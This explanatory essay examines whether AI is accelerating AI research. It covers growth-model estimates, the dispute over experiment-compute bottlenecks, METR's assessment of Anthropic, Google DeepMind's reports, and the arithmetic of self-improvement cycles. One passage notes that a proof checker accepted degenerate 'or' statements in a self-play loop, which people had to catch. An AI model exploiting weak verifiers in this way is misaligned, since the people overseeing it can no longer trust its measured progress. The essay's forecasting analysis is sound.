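Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Work at the research organisation Forethought suggests that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which would put *r* above 1. But the computing power available for experiments also grew over those years. If it produced some of the improvement, the estimate is too high, and a large number of AI systems doing research with the same computing power would achieve less than it implies.

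The main dispute about the model is whether a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold research back. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think it likely will, while Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought think it is less likely to prevent an acceleration. The answer depends largely on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments, for example by finding smaller tests that are just as informative.

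Two simple formulas show the range of possibilities. In the first, research output is the square root of the product of labour and computing power, so more labour can always make up for missing experiments, though with diminishing returns. In the second, half of all research time is spent waiting for experiments, and adding labour doesn't shorten the wait.

| Speed-up in researchers' own work | Output if labour can replace experiments | Output if it can't |
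|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |

The columns are close when the speed-up is small and diverge as it grows, so evidence from the early stages of automation is little help in deciding which formula is right.

### The case for slow progress

In March 2026, Nathan Lambert argued in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay for the newsletter Interconnects, that AI will be central to building new models but will not cause a runaway acceleration. A runaway needs a closed loop, gains that grow with each generation, and no loss of efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three conditions, so that in hindsight progress looks more linear than exponential.

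Part of the friction comes from what agents can measure. An agent can run experiments to lower a model's test loss (its average error in predicting text) because a program scores every attempt. But a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful to people. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the last stage of training lies in gaining the final 1–3% of performance without damaging other abilities. An agent that is good at improving one number may not be good at making many ideas work together, as the best researchers do. AutoML, a set of methods for finding model designs automatically, is a precedent from Lambert's own field. It attracted great excitement but never changed Lambert's job.

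Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. Copies of the same model tend to propose similar solutions, and someone has to give them work. Lambert thinks a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, that some people can use 30 or 40, and that hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. The essay compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If agents can do a share *p* of the work and do it *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

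1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If *p* is 80%, even infinitely fast agents make the job only five times as fast. Lambert describes the remaining source of friction, that people will always decide who gets the computing power, as small.

These arguments rest on experience, and the one about agents in parallel is weaker where results are easy to check. Lambert thought it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem. Large teams of agents have since found computer-checked proofs of open problems in mathematics, where software can sort through any number of attempts without a person reading them.

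In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the self-improvement feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong as it is to sustain itself. He bases this on signs that each step of progress takes exponentially more resources, that ideas are getting harder to find, and that impressive gains by AI produce much smaller gains in research. He still expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of other technologies.

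If Naam's measure of the loop's strength corresponds to *r*, then *r* is 0.1 to 0.2 and the loop would add 11% to 25% to the long-run pace. Forethought's finding puts *r* above 1. Because the published estimates differ so much, the growth model is more useful for showing what a given pace would require than for forecasting.

In late September 2026, Naam also cited a lack of visible acceleration as a reason for doubt. That judgement depends on which models are included in the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's released models alone could fit a single jump at its Mythos model, with progress otherwise continuing at the same rate. That pattern no longer fits once the company's unreleased models are added.

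### A doubling at Anthropic

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, included those unreleased models in its evidence when it spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

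The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The wide range of estimates is a reason to be cautious about any curve fitted to a few recent models, whether or not it shows acceleration.

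METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, that share implies it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR calls the split substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

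Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word that there is no bottleneck. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which counts in its favour.

Anthropic had made a similar but less emphatic point in a public document in August, which said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning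 threshold.

### What a doubling implies about research effort

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. A model's capabilities depend on better software and more training compute. Suppose each contributed one unit of progress a year before the acceleration. If the growth of compute hasn't changed, software must now contribute three units to bring the total from two to four, so software progress must triple. The factor is somewhat smaller if software contributed more than half at the start, and Cotra uses a range of two to three.

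Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If the square-root formula holds, making software progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find at the faster pace, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain it. Cotra roughly estimates that labour would currently have to rise tenfold, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

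If half of research time were spent waiting for experiments, and extra labour could not shorten the wait, software progress could become at most twice as fast. Doubling the overall pace requires it to be three times as fast, so a doubling is evidence, provided that AI caused it, against this strict version of the experiment bottleneck. At the low end of METR's range, the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one. That requires software progress to be only 1.6 times as fast, which either formula allows.

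Cotra then argues that the acceleration could compound, with a naive extrapolation leading to superintelligence within a year. One year at double speed can't establish this, because in the growth model a single large increase in research effort raises the pace at first whatever the value of *r*. The pace then falls back as ideas get harder to find, unless effort keeps growing. Loops with *r* values of 0.2 and 1.2 could look alike in the year when AI takes over most of the coding, but they would differ in later years.

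### Steady progress at Google

Google DeepMind's safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published a month before METR's assessment, reported no significant speed-up. It attributed the model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet The News International reported that AI was writing over 75% of the laboratory's production code (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The share of code changes with around 75% AI involvement had risen from 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

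Amdahl's law offers one explanation. When people have to step into nearly nine changes in ten, their attention can limit the pace however quickly the AI writes. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 software firms in which developers using AI agents produced much more code, but their companies did not ship more software. Human review appeared to be the bottleneck. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity.

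On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the October report, but both could be true. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, and The News International uses the term for any help that AI gives scientists in designing, training and debugging its successors. AI can contribute a lot in that sense without speeding up progress if the work is also getting harder. The laboratory had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a faster release schedule doesn't necessarily mean that the models' capabilities are improving faster.

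The two laboratories may also differ. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, while Google DeepMind assessed itself, and neither result shows what is happening at the other company.

### The limits a laboratory inherits

A weak verifier is the limit most likely to persist when a self-improvement loop is applied to research. In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank the signals a system can improve against, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. They observe that systems improve most convincingly with signals near the top. This pattern comes from many different papers rather than a controlled comparison, but the experiments on filters and self-grading fit it.

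Choosing what to research is near the bottom of that ranking. Chen and colleagues divide it into judging whether a line of research was worthwhile and deciding what is worth evaluating. Better verifiers could help with the first problem but not the second, because a verifier only measures success at a goal someone has already chosen. METR's finding is limited to well-specified tasks, where good verifiers exist, so progress could have doubled on those tasks and risen much less on work that is harder to grade.

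Automated research partly shares the problem of narrowing. The proposer in R-Zero kept returning to a few types of question, and a thousand research agents running on one model may keep returning to a few types of idea. The survey also mentions "scientific amnesia", in which automated researchers behave better from one campaign to the next without accumulating any knowledge of method. But a laboratory has sources of variety that a closed loop lacks. Its users bring new problems every day, its staff read other people's papers, and it can run several different models at once.

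Laboratories routinely lift other limits. They can collect data when a model lacks facts, and pay experts or build a checker when labels are wrong. If a model's outputs have lost variety, they can go back to an earlier saved version, and if it judges its own answers poorly, they can replace it with a larger one. Nearly all the papers in the survey study improvement against a fixed outside evaluator, so they provide little evidence about an organisation that replaces its evaluators whenever they stop being useful.

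### How much of the help AI can supply

People don't have to make all these changes, since AI already made several of them in the experiments on small loops. Other models labelled faulty problems for the improved version of R-Zero and wrote training examples for the guide in Self-Guided Self-Play. In both cases, a model outside the loop helped a weaker one. A laboratory's best model has no stronger model to learn from, so it needs checks that don't depend on a better judge.

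In mathematics, AI can write candidate proofs and a program such as Lean can check them, so the number checked isn't limited by how many a person can read. In 2026, a seven-billion-parameter model in Self-Guided Self-Play kept improving for 200 rounds with Lean verifying its proofs. Much larger systems have gone from practice theorems to proofs of open problems.

The same experiments show that a proof checker does not replace human review. Lean accepted the long "or" statements that taught the solver nothing, and people had to spot such flaws and rewrite the guide's instructions. A person also has to confirm that a formal statement has the intended meaning, since the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

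Only some AI research can be checked as easily as mathematics. Speeding up a piece of code comes close, because a program can test whether the output is the same and time how long it takes. Whether a new mixture of training data will improve a large model is an empirical question, and the most reliable way to answer it is to train one. AI can propose the mixture, write the code and analyse the results, but the training run still requires computing power, so the easy checking that helped so much in mathematics is missing where it matters most. Small experiments can partly substitute for large ones, and how well they do so largely determines which formula for labour and computing power is more accurate.

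### How repeated changes set the pace

If a loop always levels off and someone always changes it, the long-run pace depends on how often the changes come and how much each one adds. Suppose a laboratory spends three months finding and building each change, then one month training until the gains level off. If each change adds ten points to a capability index, the laboratory completes three cycles a year and gains 30 points.

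Making the training ten times as fast shortens the cycle only from 4 months to 3.1 and raises the yearly gain to 39 points. Making the search for changes ten times as fast shortens the cycle to 1.3 months and raises the gain to 92 points. Doing both raises the gain to 300 points. In every case, the ceilings remain ten points apart and the loop reaches each of them. They affect speed because a person or an AI system has to work to get past them.

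In an unchanged loop, each further point takes more resources than the last, so a laboratory that can easily change the loop has reason to do so before the gains have fully levelled off.

Progress would stop altogether only if the gains from successive changes shrank quickly enough. If each change added 10% less than the one before, the total gain could never exceed 100 points, and faster cycles would only help the laboratory reach that limit sooner. If the gains shrank more slowly, or better AI found changes that people would have missed, there might be no such limit. Later steps need not be smaller, since in the arithmetic loops the range of lengths the model could safely handle widened as it trained. But it isn't clear that AI research has an endless supply of slightly harder problems, as addition does.

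A cycle also has a minimum length, because a new model can't help design its successor until its own training has finished. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that progress can approach infinite speed only if the time for one cycle, which it calls the generation time, shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every generation added the same amount but took half as long as the last, starting at one year, infinitely many generations would fit into two years. With a fixed generation time, progress can't approach infinite speed however large the improvements are, and the paper predicts that any faster-than-exponential growth will end once the cycle can't get shorter. In the example above, a laboratory that couldn't get its cycle below one month would make twelve changes a year instead of three. Its pace would then rise further only if each change brought a larger gain.
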